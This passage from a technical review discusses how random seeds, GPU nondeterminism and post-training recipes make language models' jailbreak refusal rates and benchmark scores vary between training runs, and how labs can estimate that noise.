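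Changing the safety training affected failures more than changing the pretraining run. The team replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets, then repeated the post-training on DCLM-Baseline's three base models. Among the new assistants, the correlation was again higher for pairs that shared a base model (0.966) than for pairs that shared only a recipe (0.788). But between assistants with the old and new safety data built on the same base model, the correlation was only 0.558, while the team had predicted more than 0.811. Most of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, possibly because the discarded examples included training prompts from that collection. The conclusion that failures follow the pretraining run therefore holds only when the post-training recipe stays fixed.

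### A partial explanation inside the network

Chang and colleagues also examined the models' internals to find the source of the disagreement. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. The further a prompt's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

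The refusal directions of two assistants built from one base model nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.947 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), but the average cosine is −0.021 for assistants from different runs of the same recipe. Each run seems to develop its own internal representation of refusal, so researchers cannot simply copy the direction from one run's model to another's.

The team can copy how strongly each prompt activates the refusal direction from one model to another. For every prompt, they measured how far model O's activations lay along O's own refusal direction, relative to O's average. They then edited model M's activations to lie equally far along M's refusal direction while it answered. Over twelve such transfers, this closed about half (49%) of the gap between M's ordinary agreement with another run and the agreement expected of two assistants from one base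 model. In the first three transfers, the corrected correlations rose from between 0.80 and 0.84 to about 0.90. When the team gave O's values to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less.

One number per prompt explains roughly half of the disagreement between runs, at least for DCLM-Baseline at 1B and at the one edited layer.

### How often a model fails

A model's average non-refusal rate over the jailbreak prompts is the figure that most benchmark tables would report. For this figure the recipe matters more. Chang and colleagues split the variance of the 150 averages into parts due to the recipe, the base model, the post-training seed and the sampling of answers. By WildGuard's labels, the standard deviations are:

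| Source | Standard deviation (points) | Variance (squared points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.5 | 12.3 | 51% |
| Base model within a recipe | 2.7 | 7.3 | 31% |
| Post-training seed within a base model | 2.1 | 4.4 | 18% |
| Sampling of answers | 0.15 | 0.02 | About 0.1% |

The middle two rows are B and P from the earlier formula. Sampling adds almost no variation because each model gave about 64,000 answers. When half of the answers are refusals, a single answer has a variance of about 0.25, and slightly more than half of this comes from differences between repeated answers to the same prompt. Dividing that part by 64,000 and taking the square root gives roughly the 0.15 points in the table. Prompt difficulty does not contribute because every model answered the same prompts.

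Together, B and P give a standard deviation of 3.4 points among models of a single recipe. This is about as large as the 3.5 points between recipes, so a gap between two models is weak evidence about their data. The same base models have a pooled standard deviation of only 0.58 points on the average of ten capability benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, but a lab that estimated its noise from benchmark scores would greatly underestimate the noise on refusals.

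WildGuard counts too many answers as non-refusals, so Chang and colleagues corrected for this and recomputed the shares of variance. The corrected shares are 49% for the recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% for the base model (16% to 59%) and 19% for the post-training seed (11% to 37%). These estimates agree with the team's prediction that the base model would contribute more variance than the post-training seed, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

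Much of the variance attributed to the recipe comes from the heavily filtered recipe described above. Its models failed to refuse 66.4% of the time, as classified by WildGuard, compared with 46.4% to 57.6% for the other 24 recipes. Leaving out that recipe and holding the other variance components fixed, the published recipe averages give a standard deviation between recipes of about 2.1 points instead of 3.5. The recipe's share of the variance then falls from 51% to about 28%, below the base model's share. A wide interval is unsurprising when one recipe affects the estimate this much.

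### Other judges and other prompts

The shares also depend on which classifier labels the answers. Chang and colleagues relabelled the answers with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, and repeated the analysis on other kinds of prompt. Standard deviations appear in brackets where the team reports them.

| Prompts | Label | Recipe | Base model | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Not a refusal, by WildGuard | 51% (3.5) | 31% (2.7) | 18% (2.1) |
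| Jailbreaks | Harmful answer, by WildGuard | 64% | 24% | 13% |
| Jailbreaks | Not a refusal, by Qwen3Guard | 23% (1.7) | 49% (2.4) | 28% (1.8) |
| Jailbreaks | Not a refusal, where both classifiers agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Plain harmful requests | Not a refusal, by WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless prompts | Not a refusal, by WildGuard | 12% (1.6) | 72% (4.1) | 16% (1.9) |

When Qwen3Guard replaces WildGuard, the recipe's standard deviation halves but the base model's hardly changes. One possible reason is that WildGuard makes more mistakes on the writing style of some recipes than others, which would look like an effect of the data. The team found no evidence that WildGuard's error rate depends on the recipe, but they had only about 16 hand-labelled answers per recipe, enough to detect only a very large difference. In a separate audit, Qwen3Guard was right about 60% of the time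 when the two classifiers disagreed, so there is little reason to prefer WildGuard's larger estimate for the recipe.

The claim that the recipe matters most for how often a model fails is therefore tentative. The finding that the run matters most for which prompts fail is much firmer, because it holds with both classifiers and on every set of prompts the team tried.

On harmless prompts the base model accounts for most of the variation, and here the interval for its share (50% to 89%) does not overlap the one for the recipe (0% to 30%). Among the twelve assistants first built on DCLM-Baseline, the four from the first base model answered between 57% and 64% of the harmless prompts, and the four from the second answered between 69% and 74%. On jailbreak prompts all eight scored between 47% and 51%. A lab with one assistant from each of these base models would have found them about equally resistant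 to jailbreaks, and might have attributed the second one's greater helpfulness to a change in its data.

### How far the judge over-counts

To check WildGuard's accuracy, the same two researchers labelled 400 answers to jailbreak prompts from the 150 models. After weighting the sample to match the full set, they judged 29.7% of the answers to be non-refusals, while WildGuard labelled 54.9% as non-refusals. WildGuard identified 97.7% of the non-refusals the researchers found, but they agreed with only 52.8% of its non-refusal labels.

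Chang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying WildGuard's rates by that precision, which they estimated separately for the two prompt collections. The correction lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%. The standard deviations would shrink by about the same factor, to roughly 1.8 points for the recipe, 1.4 for the base model and 1.1 for the post-training seed. Their relative sizes hardly change, and neither do the correlations, because multiplying a model's rates by a constant doesn't affect its correlation with other models.

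The human labels are also imperfect. Before discussing their disagreements, the two researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.768 on whether an answer was a refusal. In 27 of the 28 cases where one saw a refusal and the other a harmless form of compliance, the same person saw the refusal. A stricter pair of labellers could have produced a noticeably different average rate.

### Seeds in fine-tuning and sampling

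Most earlier studies of randomness in safety behaviour repeated only a later stage of training, or none. Chang and colleagues summarize three such studies. Lu and colleagues (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens. The branches' refusal behaviour was similar after supervised fine-tuning but differed after the full post-training, which was identical for every branch. Fraser and colleagues (2025) found that the random seed used in later fine-tuning on harmless data affects how harmful a model is overall.

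Larsen (2026) changed only the sampling seed and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. On average, this flipped the model's safety decision on about a quarter of the prompts. Figures from Chang and colleagues suggest that, for assistants built on DCLM-Baseline, two answers to the same jailbreak prompt would get different labels about 27% of the time. Noise this large is a serious problem for tests that use one answer per prompt.

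Chang and colleagues also measured the effect of the last training stage alone. They did supervised fine-tuning once on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, then ran preference training with three different seeds. The refusal rate ranged over 6.3 points on WildJailbreak and 7.6 points on a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. A repeat with the same seed stayed within 1.6 points of the original on every prompt collection. Across the harmful prompts, any two seeds had a corrected correlation above 0.98. A new post-training seed seems to change how willing a model is to refuse in general, while largely preserving which harmful prompts it is most likely to answer.

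In collections of BERT models, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that a new fine-tuning seed added more disagreement on individual predictions than a new pretraining seed, the reverse of the result on jailbreaks. This may be because fine-tuning BERT for a task usually adds a small classifier whose random starting parameters depend on the seed, while in the post-training of Chang and colleagues the seed changed only the order of the examples.

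Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier test of whether a second pretraining run on the same data, with the same safety training, would fail on the same jailbreaks. They measured refusals, while Sellam and colleagues and van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias. None of the three groups measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception or misalignment in the sense of the lab's invented test. Their standard deviations do not carry over to such scores, which may depend on different parts of training. A lab comparing two data mixes on one of these measures would have to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation itself.

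## Initialization, data order and hardware as sources of the variation

Fixing the initialization removes little of the variation between runs, even though everything the model learns starts from it. Fixing the data order also removes little, and two runs that share both still end up almost as far apart as two runs with unrelated seeds. A lab therefore can't make its comparisons of data mixes much less noisy by holding these two sources fixed.

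### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured each source of randomness by letting it vary while holding the others constant. They trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times per condition on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the last condition they fixed every source and changed only one randomly chosen starting weight, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number can represent.

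| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random alteration of training images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources contributed independently, their variances would add, giving a combined standard deviation of √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²), or 0.47 points. The measured standard deviation is 0.26 points, about the same as for any one source.

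In one example, a one-bit change moved an initial weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the training images, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but two models that start one bit apart typically give different predictions for about one test image in ten.

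Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source of randomness that changes the weights causes at least as much variation as changing a single bit of them, so initialization is not special. They found the same pattern in a small recurrent language model. The standard deviation of its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 0.20 when only the initialization varied, 0.19 when one bit changed and 0.18 when everything varied. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task where accuracy exceeds 99%. Models one bit apart disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

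### Why GPU arithmetic does not repeat exactly

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and may combine their partial results in whatever order they finish, which can change between runs.

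No seed controls that order. Summers and Dinneen could only turn the behaviour off in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, and doing so slowed training by about 15%. The discrepancy in a single operation is tiny (0.003% in one of their tests), but a single changed bit is enough to make training runs diverge.

Chang and colleagues looked for the point at which identically configured language-model pretraining runs begin to differ. They started three 1B runs from the same weights, with the same seed, code and settings, two on one machine and the third on another with the same type of GPU. After the first training step, 93 to 96 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed. They suspect the attention layers, whose gradient computation adds up contributions in an unpredictable order, but did not isolate the cause.

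The gap between two runs was measured as the distance between their weights, divided by the length of one run's weight vector. For runs on the same machine, it grew about 7,600-fold, from 0.0000025 after step 1 to 0.019 after step 100. Between the two machines it was 0.020, so keeping both runs on the same machine made almost no difference. The training log prints the loss to four digits, and the logged losses first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26, so the runs would have looked identical to a researcher who compared only the first few lines of the logs.

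### How the difference grows

Each training step updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss, which depends on the parameters' current values. Two runs with slightly different parameters therefore take slightly different steps, and each step adds a new difference to the old one. Whether the total difference grows or shrinks depends on the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters.

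The loss of a linear model has a single low region, or basin, so two runs that start close together converge to the same minimum. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, the two runs stayed almost identical throughout training, and no test prediction changed. With one hidden layer added, a one-bit change gave a standard deviation of 0.28 points of accuracy. The loss of a network with hidden layers has many basins, and a small displacement can determine which one a run enters.

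Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when during training this happens. They train a network for a while, copy it, add a small perturbation to one copy, and then train both copies with exactly the same data and no other randomness. At the end they draw a straight line between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, and compute the loss of the networks along it. The barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

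L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

where L is the training loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the researchers treat the two networks as belonging to one basin. Perturbing a single weight early in training reliably left the copies in different basins, but the same perturbation later did not. Wider or shallower networks and a slower increase of the learning rate at the start made training less sensitive, though no combination removed the sensitivity near initialization.

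Summers and Dinneen had reported a slower decline. When they kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes over the data and then let a seed vary, the spread in final accuracy was almost as large as before. Kwok and colleagues apply only one perturbation, while Summers and Dinneen let the runs differ at every later step. Two networks in the same basin can also have different accuracies.

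A standard approximation treats training as a linear system, in which a small difference grows exponentially at a fixed rate. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between weights nor the barrier grows that way over training. The 1B runs of Chang and colleagues show why growth at a fixed rate could not last. In one rerun with the same seed as an existing run, the distance between the rerun and the original reached 86% of the distance between two unrelated runs by step 2,500 and 94% by step 35,000, about halfway through training. After that it hardly changed.

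At the end of training, the relative distance between the weights of the rerun and the original was 1.34, compared with 1.42 between two runs with different seeds. Two perpendicular vectors of length one are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the weights of runs with different seeds were nearly perpendicular. The rerun's weights were still slightly similar to the original's because of their shared start, with a cosine of 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for runs with different seeds.

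Reordering the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, greatly changes the weights but not the network's outputs. The difference between two models' weights is therefore not enough to show how differently they behave, so the comparison also needs measurements of loss and behaviour.

### Separating initialization from data order

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, study how to train language models when text is scarce and computing power is not. One of their methods averages the predictions of several models, so they needed to know which kind of randomness makes models differ. For each condition, they trained five models of 300 million parameters, with 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text. They used Google's TPU chips in a mode that makes computations reproducible bit for bit, so the two seeds were the only sources of randomness.

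| What varied | Standard deviation of validation loss | Variance (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization and data order | 0.0082 | 67.4 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 | 57.8 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 | 52.0 |

If the two sources were independent and additive, varying both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured value is 0.0082, and varying either source alone produces roughly 90% of that.

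The overlap can be estimated by splitting the variance into three parts: I, due to initialization alone; O, due to data order alone; and X, due to the particular combination of the two. Varying both seeds gives I + O + X. Varying only the initialization gives I + X on average, and varying only the order gives O + X. Subtracting the rows of the table gives about 10 for O and 15 for I, which leaves about 42 for X, nearly two thirds of the total. On these figures, few initializations are good or bad in general. Most of the variation comes from how an initialization combines with a data order, so a lab that found a lucky initialization could not count on it after reshuffling the data.

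These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, here from about 0.005 to 0.024. That range includes 0.0105, so this experiment alone cannot rule out that the two sources simply add. Summers and Dinneen provide stronger evidence for overlap, since they used 100 runs per condition and the additive prediction was far outside the error. Kim and colleagues also cite Jordan (2024) for the finding that a small amount of instability is enough to produce most of the variance in a final model's loss.

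Madaan and colleagues varied only the initialization across their ten 7B models. If the ratio in the table held at that size and for benchmark scores, their figures for run-to-run variation would be only about 7% too low.

### What a new data order changes

"Data order" means different things in different training programs. Kim and colleagues cut their corpus into fixed windows of text and then shuffled the windows, so a new data seed changes only the order of the sequences. The code used to train the Pythia models shuffles the documents first and then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed produces sequences that no other run has seen. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition".

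Two runs on the same corpus can split an article at different points, which changes the context for predicting its tokens. If a 3,000-token article begins at the start of a 2,049-token sequence, its first 2,049 tokens stay together. If it begins 1,500 tokens into the sequence, the cut falls after its 549th token. A model predicts each token only from earlier tokens in the same sequence, so it predicts the article's 600th token from 599 tokens of the article in the first case and from 50 in the second.

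This is a larger change than reshuffling fixed windows, but it may not add much variation, because a far smaller change already produces most of the variation. The Pythia runs cannot test this because each seed sets both the initialization and the batch composition.

### Repeating a 1B run

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of the seed on behaviour by retraining one of DataDecide's 1B base models. They made two full reruns from its original seed on different hardware and software. The starting weights matched the original exactly. To check that they had also reconstructed the data order, they compared losses, since a model has a lower loss on text it has just trained on. On the last 50 batches before step 1,250, the released 150M models had a loss about 0.30 lower under the reconstructed order for their own seed than under any other order.

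They also made two partial reruns, one with the initialization of base model 1 and the data order of base model 2, and the other with the reverse. They post-trained every base model four times and compared the resulting assistants by the corrected correlation between their non-refusal rates on the jailbreak prompts. The two experiments used slightly different post-training setups, so the figures are comparable only within each experiment.

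| Experiment | What the two base models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full reruns | Everything (one base model, post-trained twice) | 0.985 |
| Full reruns | Initialization and data order | 0.844 |
| Full reruns | Recipe only | 0.814 |
| Partial reruns | Everything (one base model, post-trained twice) | 0.985 |
| Partial reruns | Initialization only | 0.822 |
| Partial reruns | Data order only | 0.822 |
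| Partial reruns | Recipe only | 0.823 |

Sharing the full seed closes only 18% of the gap between unrelated runs and a shared base model, and that gain is uncertain. Its interval reflects only variation from the choice of prompts, and the three pairs of unrelated base models ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, close to the lowest same-seed pair at 0.839. On harmless prompts the order reversed, with 0.819 for the same seed and 0.851 for different seeds.

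Different hardware does not explain the low agreement. The two reruns used the same kind of machine and the same software, and they correlated with each other at 0.851. That is 0.011 higher than the correlation between the first rerun and the original, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

The partial reruns show no benefit from sharing either component, but they used four base models. Leaving out one base model at a time gives standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05 for the differences, so a moderate effect could go unnoticed. The full reruns limit how large such an effect could be, since sharing both components added only about 0.03.

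Capability scores diverge too. When Chang and colleagues repeated a 150M run from its original seed, its average over ten benchmarks differed from the original's by 1.3 run-to-run standard deviations, close to the √2 (about 1.4) typical of two runs with unrelated seeds.

### Giving both arms the same seed

Giving both arms of a comparison the same seed controls less than many experimenters would expect. The modified data changes the first gradients by far more than one bit, and GPU arithmetic would make the runs diverge even if the data were identical. In code that shuffles whole documents, removing some of them generally also changes the order of the rest, even with the same seed.

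The cost appears in the variance of the difference between the arms. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and r the correlation between the scores of two runs that share a seed, this variance is

2σ²(1 − r)

For the lab with a standard deviation of 4 points, an r of zero leaves the standard deviation of the difference at 5.7 points, as calculated earlier. If sharing an initialization gave an r of 15/67, the share of variance that the rough calculation above assigns to initialization alone, the standard deviation of the difference would fall only to 5.0 points. The partial reruns show no sign of even that much correlation. Reusing the seed does no harm, but the analysis should treat the two arms as separate runs.

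Arms that branch from one late checkpoint can be close to matched copies, unlike arms that share only a seed. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although more pretraining made some language models less stable in later fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues saw this stability when they post-trained one base model twice with the same seed. GPU noise separated the logged losses by the third step, but the final weights were 6.4 apart, compared with 34.3 when the post-training seed changed.

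## Estimating run-to-run noise without extra full runs

Ten runs of a 1B recipe would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, based on the compute Chang and colleagues used, so researchers have tried to estimate run-to-run noise from a single run. They either measure how much the score changes between its last few checkpoints, or copy a late checkpoint several times and finish training each copy on different data. Both estimates tend to be too low because the models being compared share most of their training.

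### Noise between checkpoints

A model's benchmark score keeps changing even when the model has almost finished learning. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on ARC Challenge spanned a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model's training. The researchers asked whether this variation could replace repeated runs as a measure of noise.

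A team mostly at Ai2 trained 20 models of 1B parameters on one data mix, using about 23,000 GPU-hours. Ten models differed only in initialization and ten only in data order. The team tested about 160 checkpoints per run and computed four measures of noise for each benchmark.

The team measured initialization noise using ten runs with different initializations. They averaged each run's scores over its last 20 checkpoints, to smooth out fluctuations between checkpoints, and took the standard deviation of the ten averages. They computed data-order noise the same way from the other ten runs.

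Total variation measures movement over one whole run. If U(t) is the score at checkpoint t and T is the last checkpoint, then

total variation = (1/T) × Σ |U(t) − U(t−1)| − (1/T) × (U(T) − U(0))

The subtraction removes the model's improvement, so a score that rises at every checkpoint has a total variation of zero.

Checkpoint noise uses only the last n checkpoints of a run. If their scores are m₁ to mₙ and the mean is m̄, then

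noise = √( Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

This is the relative standard deviation, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. (The published formula has m̄ under the square root, which must be a misprint, since the team divides by the mean to make the result independent of units.)

Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more initialization noise (R² = 0.82), data-order noise (R² = 0.86), and total variation (R² = 0.95). Heineman and colleagues therefore adopted checkpoint noise as their estimate, since it requires no extra training.

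### Comparing noise with signal

A noisy benchmark can still separate recipes if their scores are far enough apart. The team therefore compares the noise with the spread of scores among models trained with similar computing budgets. They call this spread the signal and measure it by relative dispersion, the largest gap between any two models divided by the average score of all the models:

signal = max |mⱼ − mₖ| / m̄

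The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the checkpoint noise.

Suppose the last five checkpoints of a run score 40.2, 39.6, 40.4, 39.8 and 40.0. Their mean is 40 and their standard deviation is 0.32 points, so the noise is 0.32/40, or 0.0079. If 25 recipes average 40 and range from 38.9 to 41.1, the signal is 2.2/40, or 0.055. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.055/0.0079, or about 7.

If the 25 recipes were equally good and their scores differed only by checkpoint noise, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 3.9 standard deviations on average. A ratio near 4 would therefore be no evidence that the recipes differ, and a ratio of 7 is weaker evidence than it appears.

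Among DataDecide's models, the signal is nearly the same on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (0.056), and MMLU (0.054). But the noise is about 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so MMLU's signal-to-noise ratio is more than twice as high. The ratio also changes with model size. Heineman and colleagues computed it for the OLMo 2 models by comparing them with independently developed models of similar cost. HellaSwag's ratio fell from 40 at 1.5B to 8 at 32B, mainly because the larger models' scores were closer together. MATH's ratio rose from 2.3 to 10.2 as models became able to solve some of the problems.

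In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used the same name for a different quantity. For LilMoo, a small Hindi language model, they divided a benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation across checkpoints. Like the ratio that Madaan and colleagues computed across runs, this one can be high on a test where the model only guesses. It can also be low on a test where the model improves steadily, because the improvement increases the standard deviation. The team also checked whether scores rose with training. They kept the Hindi version of MMLU in their test suite even though LilMoo never scored five points above chance on it.

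### Does the ratio predict good decisions?

Labs compare small models in order to choose data for large ones. Decision accuracy measures how often this works. For recipes a and b, let s_a and s_b be the scores of two small models and m_a and m_b the scores of two large ones. Decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of recipes for which

sign(s_a − s_b) = sign(m_a − m_b)

DataDecide's 25 recipes make 300 pairs. A decision accuracy of 80% means that 240 of them come out in the same order with the small models as with the large ones. Guessing would get about half of them right.

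Heineman and colleagues used DataDecide's models of 60 million to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking of its 1B models. Across benchmarks, the small models' signal-to-noise ratio correlates with decision accuracy at R = 0.791, while signal or noise alone correlates only weakly with it. Low noise is not enough when the recipes score close together, as they do on HellaSwag. ARC Challenge spreads the recipes further apart, but its scores are noisier.

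The correlation is probably slightly overstated, because the team chose relative dispersion from more than 20 measures of spread after seeing that it gave the best prediction on these same data. An appendix also gives a lower R² for it, 0.57. However, the standard deviation between recipes, a more common measure, does almost as well there, so the finding doesn't depend on using relative dispersion. A high ratio also doesn't guarantee good decisions. On SQuAD the 1B models have a ratio of 23.8, but 150M models order only 59.7% of the pairs the same way.

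The target ranking is also noisy because the team used one 1B run per recipe. Retraining the larger models would swap some pairs, so even a perfect small experiment could not reach 100% agreement with the ranking.

Ai2 used the ratio to choose benchmarks for its next family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). It computed the ratio from the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and ten outside models of similar cost. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between favouring one answer and favouring the other, and replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where it could.

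### Reducing the noise

Heineman and colleagues tested three remedies, the simplest of which is to average the scores of a run's last five checkpoints. When they did this for both the 60M and the 1B models, scoring each by the probability it gave to correct answers, decision accuracy for the average of 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Single tasks changed less. The team writes that averaging helped on all but two tasks, but their figures include small declines on five of the 16 knowledge tests they list. The largest gain among those 16 tests is 1.6 points, or about five pairs of recipes. When they scored models by accuracy instead, decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose much more, from 62.2% to 77.3%.

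Averaging over checkpoints can also reverse a result. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on an artificial language of matching brackets before training them on ordinary text. At step 10,000, one 500M model trained this way led its baseline by 2.93 points on BLiMP, a grammar test. But averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, it trailed by 0.28 points, and it led at only two of the six.

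A second remedy is to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. The team ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping the best six topics of AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions, raised decision accuracy by 5 points. They appear to have chosen the topics and measured the gain on the same recipes, so new recipes might benefit less. They also suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of poor questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected there by chance.

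Every benchmark tested improved with more questions up to about 1,000, but some gained little after that. Just 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, had less checkpoint noise than all of AutoBencher.

The most effective remedy was to replace accuracy with bits per byte, a continuous metric. It equals −log₂(p)/b, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer and b is the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. For example, an eight-byte answer with a probability of 1/16 scores 4/8, or 0.5. Bits per byte changes whenever the probability changes, even slightly, while accuracy changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong.

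| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual metric | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
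| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The ratios in the table are for 1B models, and decision accuracy is for 150M models predicting the ranking at 1B. The gains are largest where small models can't do the task. The ratio alone can be misleading, since on CommonsenseQA it rose almost eightfold while decision accuracy fell. Decision accuracy also uses the same metric at both sizes, so the 90% for MATH measures how well small models predict which 1B model will assign higher probability to correct solutions, which may not be the one that solves more problems.

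### What checkpoint noise leaves out

The R² of 0.82 shows that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tend to have noisy runs, but not that the two standard deviations are equal. Suppose that on three benchmarks the checkpoint standard deviations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 points, and the run-to-run standard deviations are 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4. The correlation is perfect, yet the run-to-run standard deviation is three times as large on each benchmark. A lab that set its 5% significance threshold from the checkpoint standard deviation would find a significant difference between two runs of the same recipe about half the time.

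The way Heineman and colleagues compute initialization noise makes this gap easy to overlook. Averaging each run over 20 checkpoints removes most of the checkpoint noise, so their figure describes how far apart the runs' underlying levels are. A score from one final checkpoint varies for both reasons. If S is the standard deviation of the underlying levels, C is the checkpoint standard deviation, and the two are independent, then the final score has a variance of

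S² + C²

If S is 0.6 and C is 0.4, the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.72 points, and checkpoint noise accounts for less than a third of the variance. Averaging five independent checkpoints reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, but averaging more cannot bring it below 0.6 because it reduces only checkpoint noise, which is one of many sources.

For a rough comparison at 7B, the table shows the checkpoint noise that Heineman and colleagues measured over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B next to the spread between the ten 7B runs of Madaan and colleagues. Both are percentages of the score.

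| Benchmark | Between checkpoints of one run | Between runs with different initializations |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| PIQA | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| SIQA | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Checkpoint noise would have been a good substitute for run-to-run noise on HellaSwag and a poor one on TriviaQA. But OLMo 2 7B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, compared with 210 billion for the other models, and higher scores usually have a smaller relative standard deviation. So we can't tell from this comparison how large the gap between the two kinds of noise is for any one recipe.

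Variation among neighbouring checkpoints probably understates variation between runs, because the checkpoints share an initialization and almost all of their training history. In Chang and colleagues' reruns, two runs had moved nearly as far apart as unrelated runs by the middle of training. The last checkpoints of a single run all share whatever that run had learned differently by then, so comparing them misses those differences. Checkpoint noise also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Lowering it further at the end of training would make the last checkpoints more alike without bringing separate runs closer together.

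Noise estimates from checkpoints can also be too high if the model is still improving. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists a 1.6B model's average score on ten benchmarks after every tenth of its training. The last five values are 54.0, 54.3, 54.7, 55.0 and 55.7, which have a standard deviation of 0.66 points. Nearly all of that comes from the model's improvement, because the standard deviation around a straight line through the values is only about 0.13. Checkpoints for a noise estimate should therefore be close together, or the researcher should subtract the trend first.

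The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the number of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from the 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and compared each subset's standard deviation with that of all 30. On ARC Challenge, subsets of five came within 20% of the full value 44% of the time, and subsets of 20 did so 98% of the time. The 98% figure is too optimistic because each subset of 20 contains two-thirds of the checkpoints it is compared with. With 20 independent scores from a normal distribution, the estimate would be within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

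All 30 benchmarks in the study measure knowledge, mathematics or programming in base models. Nobody has shown that checkpoint noise tracks the variation in refusal rates, which Chang and colleagues found had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between base models trained with the same recipe. A lab could post-train the last five checkpoints of one run and compare their refusal rates, but because the checkpoints are nearly the same base model, the spread would mostly reflect post-training and would miss the differences between separate pretraining runs. Late training can affect refusals, since the branches Lu and colleagues trained in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) diverged after identical post-training, but those branches had deliberately different final data.

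### Branching the last tenth of a run

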